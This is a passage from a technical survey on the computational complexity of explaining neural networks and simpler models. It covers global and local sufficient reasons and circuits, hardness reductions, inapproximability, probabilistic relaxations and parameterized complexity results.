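The hardness proof starts from a known Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem about tautologies, which are formulas that are true for all values of their variables. The input is a tautology made of terms joined by OR, where each term is an AND of three conditions. The problem is to decide whether some k of the terms form a tautology by themselves.

A tautology with shorter terms illustrates the problem:

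x OR (NOT x) OR (NOT y) OR (x AND y).

For k = 2 the answer is yes, because x OR (NOT x) is always true.

For each of the n variables x, the network has an input neuron and two "variable neurons", one for x and one for NOT x. Each term has a neuron that computes the AND of its conditions. A guard neuron adds up all the variable neurons with bias −(n − 1). (The paper omits the minus sign, but the proof only works with it.) For each term, another neuron computes the AND of the term and the guard, and the output neuron gives 1 if any of these last neurons is active.

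Exactly n of the 2n variable neurons are active on every input, so the guard outputs 1 in the full network. If a circuit lacks even one variable neuron, only n − 1 are active on some input, and both the guard and the circuit output 0. The full network outputs 1 on every input because the formula is a tautology, so a globally sufficient circuit must keep the guard and all the variable neurons. It can leave out only terms, which take two neurons each. The circuit outputs 1 on every input exactly when the terms it keeps form a tautology. A limit of 3n + 2k + 2 neurons allows k terms. In the example, that limit is 12 of the network's 16 neurons.

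Without the guard, a circuit could leave out variable neurons that its terms don't use and spend the savings on extra terms.

Finding the smallest circuit for one input is trivial in this network. The circuit contains the input and output neurons, the n variable neurons active on that input, the guard, and the two neurons of any one term that is true on it, which makes 2n + 4 neurons. The problem becomes hard only when one set of terms must work for all inputs.

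The difference also affects which tools are available. Adolfi and colleagues note that an NP-complete query can be translated efficiently into SAT, for which good solvers exist. If NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ, as most theorists believe, the global query has no such translation.

### Why the global set of features is unique

A feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. A global sufficient reason must contain every relevant feature. If it left one out, some pair of inputs differing only in that feature would agree on every feature in the reason and still get different outputs.

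The relevant features are also sufficient to determine the output. If two inputs agree on all of them, you can turn one into the other by changing irrelevant features one at a time, and none of these changes affects the output. The set of relevant features is therefore the only subset-minimal global sufficient reason, and also the minimum-size one.

The only global sufficient reason for the function f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) is the full set {x₁, x₂, x₃}, because flipping x₁ changes the output at (0,0,0), flipping x₂ changes it at (0,0,1), and flipping x₃ changes it at (0,1,0). But at the input (1,1,1), {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both subset-minimal local sufficient reasons.

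A single input can have many local reasons. Bassan and colleagues use the function that outputs 1 when at least half of its features are 1. At the all-ones input, any half of the features is a minimum-size sufficient reason. With 30 features, that input has about 155 million such reasons, but the function has only one global reason, which contains all 30 features.

The global query is thus equivalent to asking whether the network has at most k relevant features. A "no" answer can be checked in polynomial time given k + 1 features, each with two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs, so the query is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard, even for k = 0, where the question is whether the network's output is constant. Given a formula φ and a new variable y, a network that computes φ AND y is constant exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

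For the global query, a program could run a neural network verifier once per feature, in any order, and drop each feature that the verifier proves unnecessary. A network with 100 features needs 100 runs, although a single run can take exponential time. For the local query, no polynomial number of runs is enough in the worst case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

A subset-minimal circuit, by contrast, need not be unique. In the small network from the first section, the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B and C are both subset-minimal and both match the network on inputs 0 and 1, but they share no hidden neurons. The argument for features doesn't carry over because it relies on an irrelevant feature having no effect under *any* setting of the others, whereas a neuron that can be deleted from the full network may become necessary once other neurons are gone.

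### Decision trees and linear models

Bassan and colleagues compared local and global queries for the three kinds of model that Barceló and colleagues had studied. Two of the queries are about whether a single feature is necessary or redundant. A feature is necessary at an input if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if no subset-minimal sufficient reason does. It is globally necessary if it is necessary at every input, and globally redundant if it is redundant at every input. Each cell gives the local result before the slash and the global result after it.

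| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Redundant feature | coNP-complete / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Necessary feature | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |

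Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a list of feature values. A feature is relevant exactly when two leaves with different outputs require different values for that feature and for no other. Comparing every pair of leaves therefore finds all the relevant features in polynomial time.

For perceptrons, finding or checking a sufficient reason is harder globally than locally, while each of the two queries about single features has the same complexity in both forms. At a given input, an algorithm can compute the weighted sum of the fixed features and how far the free features could move it. A global claim must hold for all possible values of the fixed features, and some of these may bring the sum close enough to the threshold for a free feature to push it across. Bassan and colleagues prove hardness from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given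 target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Take a perceptron that outputs 1 when

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ + y ≥ 12.

The feature y can change the output only if the other three features contribute exactly 11. They do when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so {x₁, x₂, x₃} is not a global sufficient reason. If the target is 12 and the threshold is 13, no choice of numbers adds up to the target, so y is irrelevant.

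This hardness depends on weights with many digits. If a perceptron has 1,000 features and its weights are whole numbers from −128 to 127, its sum can take at most 255,001 values. A program can find which values occur by adding one feature at a time, which makes the global check easy.

Bassan and colleagues interpret the perceptron results as evidence that linear models are interpretable locally but not globally. But the global query is also cruder, since it only identifies the features that the model ever uses. A feature that matters on a single input out of billions counts as much as one that matters on all of them. So even when a global query is easy to answer, the answer may not be very informative about the model.

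### When some inputs cannot occur

The uniqueness proof changes one feature at a time, so it works only if all the inputs along the way can occur. Suppose (0,0) and (1,1) are the only possible inputs and they have different outputs. Either feature alone distinguishes them, so {x₁} and {x₂} are both subset-minimal. The path from one input to the other must go through (1,0) or (0,1), and neither can occur.

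The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) classifies the search for a small global set by how the possible inputs are specified.

| Possible inputs | Which sets to consider | Checking one set | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | Only one | Hard | coNP-complete |
| A written list | Many | Easy: compare pairs of inputs | NP-complete |
| Inputs that satisfy a given logical test | Many | Hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

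Finding the smallest set of features that determines a model's output on a given list of inputs is hard, because Vertex Cover reduces to it. Given a graph, let each vertex be a feature, and let the list contain the all-zeros input and, for each edge, the input with 1s only at that edge's two ends. The model computes the OR of all the features, so it outputs 0 on the all-zeros input and 1 on the others. A set of features distinguishes the all-zeros input from the others exactly when it contains at least one end of every edge, so finding the smallest such set means solving Vertex Cover. If the list contained every combination of feature values, the set would have to include every feature.

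Simas's Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof uses similar pairs of inputs to make the chosen features encode values for some of a formula's variables. It then uses other permitted inputs to test whether the formula holds for all values of the remaining variables. Simas used the proof assistant Lean to check several finite statements in the preprint, but not the complexity proofs.

The preprint also measures the effect on a classifier for handwritten digits. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks, reduced each block to one of four brightness levels, and trained a decision tree with 121 leaves. The tree classified 76.7% of 540 held-out images correctly. Simas asked which blocks are enough to recover the tree's predictions, whether or not they were correct.

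The held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs. On these, the smallest sufficient set has 11 blocks, and an exhaustive search found nine subset-minimal sets, five of them with 11 blocks. On all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, the only subset-minimal set has 15 blocks. Comparing at most 7,260 pairs of the tree's leaves was enough to prove this. Each of the four additional blocks has a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

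Each number is correct for its own set of inputs. Some of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like handwriting, so 15 may be too strict for a system that only receives digits. But 11 is guaranteed only for the 510 inputs on the list, and a new image may not be one of them.

### Global explanations that hold on average

Exact global reasons often include nearly every feature, as they do for the digit classifier. A weaker requirement is that the features determine the output with high probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a set S the global score

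v(S) = E_x[P(M(z) = M(x) | z agrees with x on S)],

where x and z come from the same distribution, and require a score of at least δ. The local version leaves out the average and uses one fixed x, as in the δ-relevant sets of Wäldchen and colleagues.

The two scores behave very differently. Consider a function of three features that outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, with all eight inputs equally likely.

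| Features fixed | Local score at (1,1,1) | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| Any one | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| Any two | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

As features are removed, the local score falls and then rises. At δ = 0.6, a program that starts with all three features and tries removing one would stop immediately, because every pair scores only 1/2, even though the empty set passes. Testing single removals is therefore not enough to show that a local set is subset-minimal.

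The global score v(S) is monotone, meaning that fixing another feature never lowers it. Fixing S sorts the inputs into groups that agree on S, and v(S) is the chance that two random inputs from the same group get the same output. Within a group, this chance is the sum of the squares of each output's share. Splitting the groups further can't lower it on average, because an average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average. So if a global set fails whichever single feature it loses, it also fails after losing several, and a program can find a subset-minimal set by testing single removals.

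The steps in the last column also grow, from 1/32 to 2/32 to 12/32. This property is called supermodularity, which means that a feature adds at least as much when more features are already fixed. It requires a condition such as independence between features, since a feature that always equals another adds nothing once the other is fixed. Contrastive reasons are sets of features whose change alters the output. Their corresponding score is submodular, so its gains shrink as features are added. Bassan, Huang and Katz use these properties to approximate the smallest global sets within a constant factor for a fixed dataset.

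They also prove that subset-minimal global sets take polynomial time to find for decision trees, and for any model if the distribution is a finite dataset. Finding the local versions is NP-hard in both cases. The finite-dataset result covers even large neural networks because a program can run the model once on each example, record the outputs, and calculate every score by grouping examples.

The result is weak evidence about inputs outside the dataset. If the chosen features distinguish all the examples, every group contains a single example and the score is 1, whatever the model computes. In principle, 14 binary features can distinguish 10,000 examples. A high score is informative only if the groups contain many examples.

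### Circuits that look faithful on a dataset

Adolfi and colleagues use the gap between local and global circuit queries to account for "interpretability illusions", a term they take from Friedman and colleagues (2024). They describe an illusion as a circuit or other simplification that matches the network on a dataset but fails in other tests, such as on inputs outside the original distribution. In one passage they write that the gap, together with a weaker form of minimality, explains these illusions, and in another that it "partly explains" them.

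The theorem is about the worst-case complexity of two searches, and it doesn't determine how often a circuit that passes a local test will fail a global one. In the network used in the proof, however, the smallest circuit for one input is wrong on every other input. It keeps only the variable neurons that are active on that one input, so the guard switches off on all the others.

But illusions can occur even when the search is easy. In the small network of the first section, sorting quickly finds the smallest circuit for either input, yet the circuit containing only B is right on input 0 and wrong on input 1. The search can also be hard when illusions are impossible. In the Clique construction with a disconnected input neuron, finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, but any circuit that is right on one input is right on all of them. Illusions arise because agreement on some inputs doesn't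 guarantee agreement on others, so they would still occur if P = NP.

The experiments also do not test the global query. A test on inputs from a new distribution uses a finite list, and finding a circuit that works on a finite list is still NP-complete. Adding the new inputs to the old ones therefore does not make the search Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Researchers plausibly test circuits on datasets because guarantees for every input take a lot of computation, and some failures go unnoticed as a result. But sometimes a circuit fails because the check was too weak, even though a search could find a better one. In the image classifiers that Hadad and colleagues studied, many circuits checked on three images failed on nearby images, but a search with a stronger check found robust circuits that were only slightly larger on average.

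Adolfi and colleagues also conjecture that the same gap between local and global complexity exists for their other queries. This is open for ablation, clamping and patching, because nobody has shown that the global versions are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The conjecture is false for robustness to deletion if inputs are binary, because the global query is then coNP-complete, like the local one.

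## What the inapproximability results rule out

If the smallest sufficient circuit for some input has, say, 100 neurons, a circuit with a few more is often as useful, so a fast algorithm that always came close to the minimum might be good enough. There are several ways to define "close".

- An *additive approximation* algorithm always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. If that number is 10, it returns at most 110 neurons.
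- A *constant-factor approximation* algorithm always comes within a fixed multiple of the minimum. If the factor is 2, it returns at most 200 neurons.
- A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) provides an algorithm for every percentage one might choose. The algorithm for 10% returns at most 110 neurons and the one for 1% at most 101. Each runs in polynomial time, but the exponent may grow as the percentage shrinks, for example from n¹⁰ to n¹⁰⁰.

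If the minimum is 10,000 neurons, the additive algorithm may still add only 10, while the 10% algorithm may add 1,000.

An additive algorithm would also give a PTAS. For example, to come within 1% of the minimum, the additive algorithm is accurate enough if the minimum is at least 1,000 neurons. Smaller minimums can be found by trying every circuit with fewer than 1,000 neurons, which would take far too long in practice but is still polynomial because 1,000 is a fixed number. A proof that no PTAS exists therefore rules out additive approximation too, and a proof that no constant-factor approximation exists rules out all three kinds of approximation. Adolfi and colleagues state additive theorems only for robustness, but this argument extends the conclusion to their other queries.

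### A reduction from Vertex Cover

The reduction from Clique does not establish inapproximability, because a graph without the required clique can still have a sufficient circuit only one neuron over the budget, as in the four-cycle example.

Adolfi and colleagues use Vertex Cover instead, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge. For a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges, their network has one input neuron, one neuron per vertex, two per edge and one output neuron, for a total of |V| + 2|E| + 2. According to their proof, a sufficient circuit needs both neurons of every edge and the neuron for at least one of its endpoints. If the smallest vertex cover has k vertices, the smallest circuit has 2|E| + k + 2 neurons.

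The printed proof has a gap. Every vertex neuron outputs 0 on the input the proof uses, so a circuit can leave them all out without changing anything. The proof works if we also require every hidden neuron in a circuit to have an incoming connection of non-zero weight from another neuron in the circuit.

A simpler network needs no extra rule. It has one input neuron, one hidden neuron per vertex, which copies the input, and one *output* neuron per edge, which gives 1 if the vertex neuron for at least one of its ends is active. On input 1, every output is 1. A circuit has to keep all the output neurons, so it is sufficient exactly when its vertex neurons form a vertex cover. The smallest circuit has |E| + k + 1 neurons. For the path a–b–c, these are the input neuron, the neuron for b and the two output neurons. (On input 0, every circuit outputs 0 everywhere, as the network does, so the global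 query is equally hard.)

Unless P = NP, Vertex Cover has no PTAS, even on graphs where every vertex has at most some fixed number B of edges. This limit matters because every circuit must keep |E| neurons, which count toward its size. If |E| were much larger than k, a circuit within 1% of the minimum could still correspond to a very poor cover. But the k vertices of a smallest cover touch every edge, so |E| is at most Bk. For B = 5, the smallest circuit therefore has at most 5k + k + 1 neurons, which is no more than 7k, and a circuit within 1% of the minimum gives a vertex cover within 7%. A PTAS for circuits would therefore give a PTAS for Vertex Cover on these graphs. Adolfi and colleagues make the same argument with their larger network.

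### Constant factors for circuits

This theorem does not settle whether a constant-factor approximation is possible. The networks in its proof could not exclude a factor of 2, because the whole network is always less than twice as large as the smallest circuit. In the printed proof, the whole network has |V| − k more neurons than the smallest circuit, one for each vertex outside the cover. If every vertex has an edge, there are at most |E| such vertices, since no edge joins two of them. The whole network is therefore less than 1.5 times as large as the smallest circuit. For a star with one center and 100 outer vertices, the whole network has 303 neurons and the smallest circuit has 203. In the simpler network, the ratio can get close to 2 but never reaches it.

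For networks with several output neurons, a different construction rules out approximation within any constant factor. It starts from Hitting Set, the problem of choosing the fewest elements so that every given group contains at least one of them. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Hitting Set within a constant factor, and Adolfi and colleagues use this to rule out constant-factor approximation for necessary circuits.

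The network has one input neuron, one output neuron for each of the m groups, and m + 1 hidden neurons for each element. For each element, m hidden neurons copy the input, and the last is active only if all m copies are present. When active, this last neuron switches on the output neurons of every group that contains the element. Using one element takes m + 1 neurons, as many as the input and output neurons together. If the smallest hitting set has h elements, the smallest sufficient circuit on input 1 therefore has (m + 1)(h + 1) neurons. A circuit at most twice as large can use at most 2h + 1 elements, which is at most 3h. An algorithm that approximates the smallest circuit within a factor of 2 would therefore give one that approximates Hitting Set within a factor of 3, and the same reasoning works for any other constant factor. This construction does not settle the question for networks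 with a single output neuron.

For ablation, clamping and patching, Adolfi and colleagues exclude every constant factor by reductions from Dominating Set, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

### Input features

Adolfi and colleagues also use Dominating Set to rule out constant-factor approximation for sufficient reasons, under the same assumption. Their network is the one from the patching proof without the hidden copies, so each vertex is an input feature. At the all-zeros input, holding a set of features at 0 guarantees output 1 exactly when the set is a dominating set, meaning that every vertex is in the set or adjacent to a member of it.

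The size of a sufficient reason is the number of chosen features. No features have to be in every sufficient reason the way some neurons have to be in every circuit, so approximating the smallest sufficient reason within any factor would approximate Dominating Set within the same factor.

A simple greedy algorithm approximates Dominating Set within a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of vertices, and is about 15 for a million vertices. This reduction therefore can't rule out much more than constant factors. Wäldchen and colleagues proved a far stronger result for δ-relevant sets, which fix the output with probability at least δ. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α above 0, where d is the number of features. Returning all the features is within a factor of d whenever the smallest set is not empty, so no fast algorithm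 can guarantee much better than that.

It is possible to build such a large gap directly. Take a logical formula with 100 variables. For each variable, create two blocks of 20 features, one representing "true" and the other "false". Add a million padding features, and let every feature be 1 in the input x. The function outputs 1 in two cases:

- every padding feature is 1, or
- in each pair of blocks exactly one is all ones, and the truth values these blocks represent make the formula true.

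If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing the 100 blocks that represent it, or 2,000 features, is enough. Each of the other blocks is all ones in only about one in a million random completions, so the output is 1 with probability above 0.999. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the padding can produce output 1. Leaving a single padding feature free halves the probability, so for δ = 0.9 the set must contain all million padding features. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 400 could therefore be used to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, and more padding makes the gap larger. Accepting sets with a probability of only 0.6 would not help. The theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues also holds when the algorithm has some leeway in the probability.

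Similar results hold even for simple models. A program can quickly check whether a set is δ-relevant for a decision tree, but Kozachinskiy (2023) showed in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the smallest such set is hard to approximate.

### Algorithms that sometimes fail

Adolfi and colleagues consider three more kinds of algorithm, which they call probabilistic approximations. These must still give exact answers, but may occasionally fail:

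- The algorithm is always fast, and is wrong on only a small number of instances of each size.
- The algorithm makes random choices and is always fast, and on each instance it is correct with high probability.
- The algorithm makes random choices and is always correct, and it is fast with high probability.

They state that none of their hard queries has an algorithm of any of these kinds. The proof is a short sketch that relies on several widely believed conjectures without naming them and cites earlier work by Wareham for the reasoning.

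For the two randomized kinds, assuming P ≠ NP and P = BPP is enough. Most theorists believe the second conjecture, which means that random choices never save more than a polynomial amount of time on decision problems. For the first kind, P ≠ NP is enough if the "small number" grows at most polynomially with the size of the instance.

That is a very strict limit. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit instances, so an algorithm that fails on one in a billion fails on more than 10²¹ of them. The theorem does not rule out such an algorithm, even though a user would probably never see it fail.

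### Errors in the output

The results on circuit size allow extra neurons, but the circuit must still reproduce the network's output exactly. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that accepting a larger set of features is a separate relaxation from accepting a less reliable one. The first could make it easier to choose a set, and the second makes it easier to check one. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) describes a trade-off between the number of fixed features and the distortion, which measures how much the output changes when the other features vary.

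Adolfi and colleagues leave tolerance for output errors in circuits to future work. Small changes to the simpler Vertex Cover network show that tolerance alone does not make the worst case easy. Suppose a circuit may be wrong on 10% of inputs. If we disconnect the input neuron, as in the Clique construction, this tolerance has no effect, because a circuit that is wrong on one input is wrong on all of them.

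Now suppose that the outputs are real numbers and each may be off by at most τ. If we remove the thresholds and give every connection to an output neuron the weight τ, each output of the full network is 2τ. Deleting the neuron for one endpoint of an edge changes that edge's output by τ, which is allowed, but deleting the neurons for both endpoints changes it by 2τ, which exceeds the tolerance. The circuits within the tolerance are therefore again the vertex covers, for any τ > 0.

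### Guarantees for most inputs

For input features, *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a fast algorithm by relaxing more than the requirements on the output. The algorithm may fail on some inputs, and the size of its answer is compared with an average over inputs instead of the minimum for the given input.

Let C(f) be the average size of the smallest exact sufficient reason for the model f over uniformly random binary inputs. The user chooses two error rates, ε and η. On all but a fraction η of inputs, the algorithm returns a set of features that fixes the output with probability at least 1 − ε. The size of this set is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/η, regardless of the total number of features. The running time is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features. The algorithm only needs to run the model, so the model's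 internal structure doesn't matter.

The method relies on a theorem by Smyth that connects the size of sufficient reasons to the depth of decision trees. The theorem implies that if C(f) is small, a fairly shallow tree agrees with f on nearly all inputs. The whole tree may be too large to write down, so the algorithm builds only the path that the given input follows, and the features tested on that path serve as the explanation. At each step, the algorithm adds the feature that makes the output most stable when the remaining features change at random.

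To see why the path is usually a good explanation, let x be a random input and y another random input that follows the same path. The tree gives x and y the same answer, so f(x) and f(y) can differ only if the tree is wrong about x or y. If the tree is wrong on at most a share εη/2 of inputs, then f(x) and f(y) differ with probability at most εη, averaged over x. The probability for a given x can therefore exceed ε for at most a share η of inputs. With ε = η = 0.1, the tree may be wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs.

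The function with a million padding features shows how this is compatible with the hardness results. It is hard to explain at the all-ones input, but on a random input its output is almost certainly 0, and three features are enough to guarantee that output: a padding feature that is 0, and one feature that is 0 in each block of some pair. C(f) is therefore at most about 3, and the algorithm can succeed on nearly every input while failing on the one that encodes the formula.

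The guarantee is limited in practice because real features are rarely independent and evenly distributed, although Blanc and colleagues note that parts of their approach extend to other distributions. The inputs people most want explained may also be unusual. Some functions have no short explanations. For example, if the output depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, C(f) is the total number of features.

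*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) keeps the guarantee for every input but restricts the model to decision trees and several other kinds of classifier. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding δ-relevant sets from which no single feature can be dropped, though such a set can be much larger than the smallest δ-relevant set.

Averaging over inputs is less promising for circuits. In the Vertex Cover network with the disconnected input neuron, every input has the same smallest sufficient circuit, so no input is easier than the others.

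## Which restrictions make the problems tractable

NP-hardness describes how running time grows with the size of the whole instance. Researchers often know more about the instance, such as that the network has only a few layers or that a circuit of ten neurons would be enough. Parameterized complexity studies whether a problem becomes easy when a quantity like these, called the parameter, stays small.

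### Running times with a parameter

Barceló and colleagues introduce the idea with Vertex Cover and Clique, which are both NP-complete. To find k vertices that touch every edge, an algorithm can pick any uncovered edge. One of its ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries both. Each choice uses up one of the k vertices, so there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices, and the running time is about 2ᵏ·n for a graph of size n. Nobody knows an algorithm like this for Clique, where trying every set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps. With 1,000 vertices and k = 10, the first method follows at most 1,024 sequences, while the second has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try.

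A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where f can be any computable function and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. A problem is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^f(k). Both running times are polynomial for each fixed k, but in XP the exponent can grow with k. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 36,864 MLP neurons. With n = 36,864 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ·n steps needs about 38 million steps, while one that tries every set of ten neurons has to check about 10³⁹ sets.

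Theorists show that a problem is probably not FPT by reducing Clique to it. The parameter of the resulting instance may depend on the clique size k but not on the size of the graph. A problem with such a reduction is W[1]-hard, so it has no FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

The condition on the parameter rules out some reductions that are sufficient to prove NP-hardness. A graph with 1,000 vertices has an independent set of size 10 exactly when it has a vertex cover of size 990. The fast algorithm for Vertex Cover doesn't help here, because it might have to follow 2⁹⁹⁰ sequences of choices. Independent Set is W[1]-hard, because swapping the edges and non-edges turns it into Clique.

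### Small circuits in shallow networks

The reduction from Clique to sufficient circuits meets this condition. The network always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron, and weights of 0 and 1. The output bias and the budget of k + k(k−1)/2 + 2 neurons depend only on k. For k = 10, the budget is 57 neurons, even when a graph with 1,000 vertices produces a network of 500,502 neurons.

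Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights, the biases and the circuit itself are all small at once. Limiting depth and circuit size isn't enough because the layers can still be wide enough to encode any graph. The problem is in XP when the parameter is the circuit's size u, since trying every set of u of the network's n neurons takes about nᵘ runs. With depth as the only parameter, it is not in XP unless P = NP, because it is NP-hard at four layers.

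Ablation is W[1]-hard under the same kinds of restrictions. For clamping and patching, the published results don't limit the number of inputs, because the networks in those proofs have one input neuron per vertex. A small change to each proof extends these results to networks with a single input neuron. In the patching network, all the hidden copies can take their input from one neuron, which is 1 for x and 0 for y. In the clamping network, the vertex neurons can move to a hidden layer after one input neuron whose connections all have weight 0.

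Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the sufficient-circuit query is FPT with the total number of neurons, N, as the parameter. The algorithm tries all 2ᴺ circuits. The query is also FPT for depth and width together, because N is at most their product. Neither result is useful at scale, since 2ᴺ has more than 11,000 digits for a network with 36,864 neurons.

These theorems leave open whether a small width alone would help, but a reduction from Subset Sum shows that it does not. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. We can build a network two neurons wide that adds the numbers one layer at a time. In each layer, one neuron supplies the next number through its bias and the other carries the running total. A last hidden neuron subtracts 5, the difference between the full total of 16 and the target, so the final result is 11. One output neuron gives 1 if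 the result is at least 11, and another gives 1 if it is at most 11.

A circuit that gives the same outputs with at least two hidden neurons missing must drop the neuron that subtracts 5. If it kept that neuron, it would need all three numbers and couldn't leave anything out. Without that neuron, it must keep numbers that add up to exactly 11, here 3 and 8. (Deleting a neuron that carries the running total only drops the numbers added so far.) Finding such a circuit solves Subset Sum, so the query is NP-hard even at width two.

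This hardness depends on numbers with many digits. If every activation is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, a layer of two neurons has only about a million possible pairs of activations. A program can go through the layers in order and record the fewest neurons needed to reach each pair.

### Testing every ablation in a chosen region

Limiting the search to a set H of neurons that a researcher has picked in advance helps. A program can then check whether a behavior survives every deletion within H by deleting each subset of H in turn and running the network. This takes at most 2^|H| runs, however many neurons lie outside H.

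| Neurons in H | Ablations | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 12 days |
| 60 | About 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

The robustness query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the size of H. A set of 20 neurons has 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. Adolfi and colleagues use a much looser bound in their proof, |H|·|H|^|H|, which is about 2 × 10²⁷ for 20 neurons.

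If the program stores the outputs, the same runs also give the smallest set of neurons in H whose deletion changes the output, the largest set one can delete without changing it, and the number of sets of each kind. These results assume that the neurons outside H stay in place. A behavior that survives every deletion in H may depend on backups outside H, so the method is most useful when a researcher already has a good idea of which neurons matter.

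Adolfi and colleagues say in their main text that robustness is FPT in |H| both for a single input and for all inputs. Their theorem for all inputs, however, also requires the number of input neurons to be small, because the algorithm repeats each ablation on every possible input. Some such condition is necessary, because the query for all inputs is coNP-hard even when H contains only one neuron. If H contains only g, the last hidden neuron of the earlier network that computes a logical formula, then the network is robust on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

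### Depth and the smallest change to an input

Barceló and colleagues asked whether a network's depth affects how hard it is to answer queries about input features. Ordinary complexity classes can't show a difference because these queries are already hard for networks with a few layers, so the researchers used a series of parameterized classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on. The levels of this series correspond to the depth of logical circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

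Their result concerns the query for the smallest change to an input that alters the output, with the number of changed features as the parameter. It applies to MLPs whose weights and biases have few digits compared with the number of neurons. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query therefore belongs to level 10 with 6 layers and is hard for level 11 with 36 layers. If all the levels are different, as theorists assume, the query is harder for 36 layers than for 6.

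The gap between the two bounds is wide. At 33 layers the theorem guarantees hardness only for level 10, so it doesn't prove that the query is harder with 33 layers than with 6. Even with 6 layers, the query is probably not FPT, because it is still hard for the first level. At any depth, though, a program can try every change of at most k features in about nᵏ runs, so the query is in XP.

Sufficient reasons are harder in this respect, because even with k = 0 the query is whether the network gives the same output on every input, which is coNP-complete for MLPs. Unless P = NP, the query is therefore not in XP when the parameter is k, the size of the reason.

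### Trees and lists of rules

Parameters have been more useful for simpler models. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) studies explanations of a black box and proves that finding a smallest one is NP-hard in general. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes full access to the model and analyzes decision trees, lists of if-then rules, decision diagrams, and ensembles that decide by majority vote. An expanded version (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,304 combinations of query and parameters for trees and rules alone. The table shows the main results for sufficient reasons in trees.

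| What stays small | Subset-minimal reason | Minimum-size reason |
|---|---|---|
| One tree of any size | In P | NP-hard |
| One tree, and the size of the reason | In P | In XP, W[1]-hard |
| The number of trees | In XP, probably not FPT | NP-hard |
| The number of trees and the size of each | FPT | FPT |
| Only the size of each tree | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |

Finding a subset-minimal reason is tractable for a few trees because an algorithm can merge them into one. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then passes through every tree, and its final leaf gets the label that the majority of the trees chose. Three trees with 100 leaves each become one tree with up to a million leaves, on which finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time. Ten such trees would give up to 10²⁰ leaves, so this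 method won't work for a typical random forest, which might have 100 trees.

Limiting the size of each tree in an ensemble doesn't make the problem tractable if the number of trees is unlimited. A tree with four leaves can compute an OR of three conditions. If a formula consists of m such ORs joined by AND, we can use one tree for each OR and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority vote is then 1 only when all m ORs are true, so deciding whether the ensemble's output is constant amounts to solving SAT.

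The FPT results for ensembles come from a general theorem about logical circuits, here meaning networks of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Ordyniak and colleagues express "S is a sufficient reason" as a fixed logical formula about the circuit. The formula is true if every consistent assignment of values to the gates that agrees with the input on S gives the same output. A known algorithm then finds the smallest S that satisfies the formula. The algorithm is FPT in the circuit's rank-width, which measures how complicated the pattern of connections is and is small if the circuit is close to a tree. The theorem does not bound how fast f grows, so it gives no estimate of the actual running time.

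This theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, because it allows only a fixed number of majority gates. A neuron that compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold works much like a majority gate, and a network has many such neurons.

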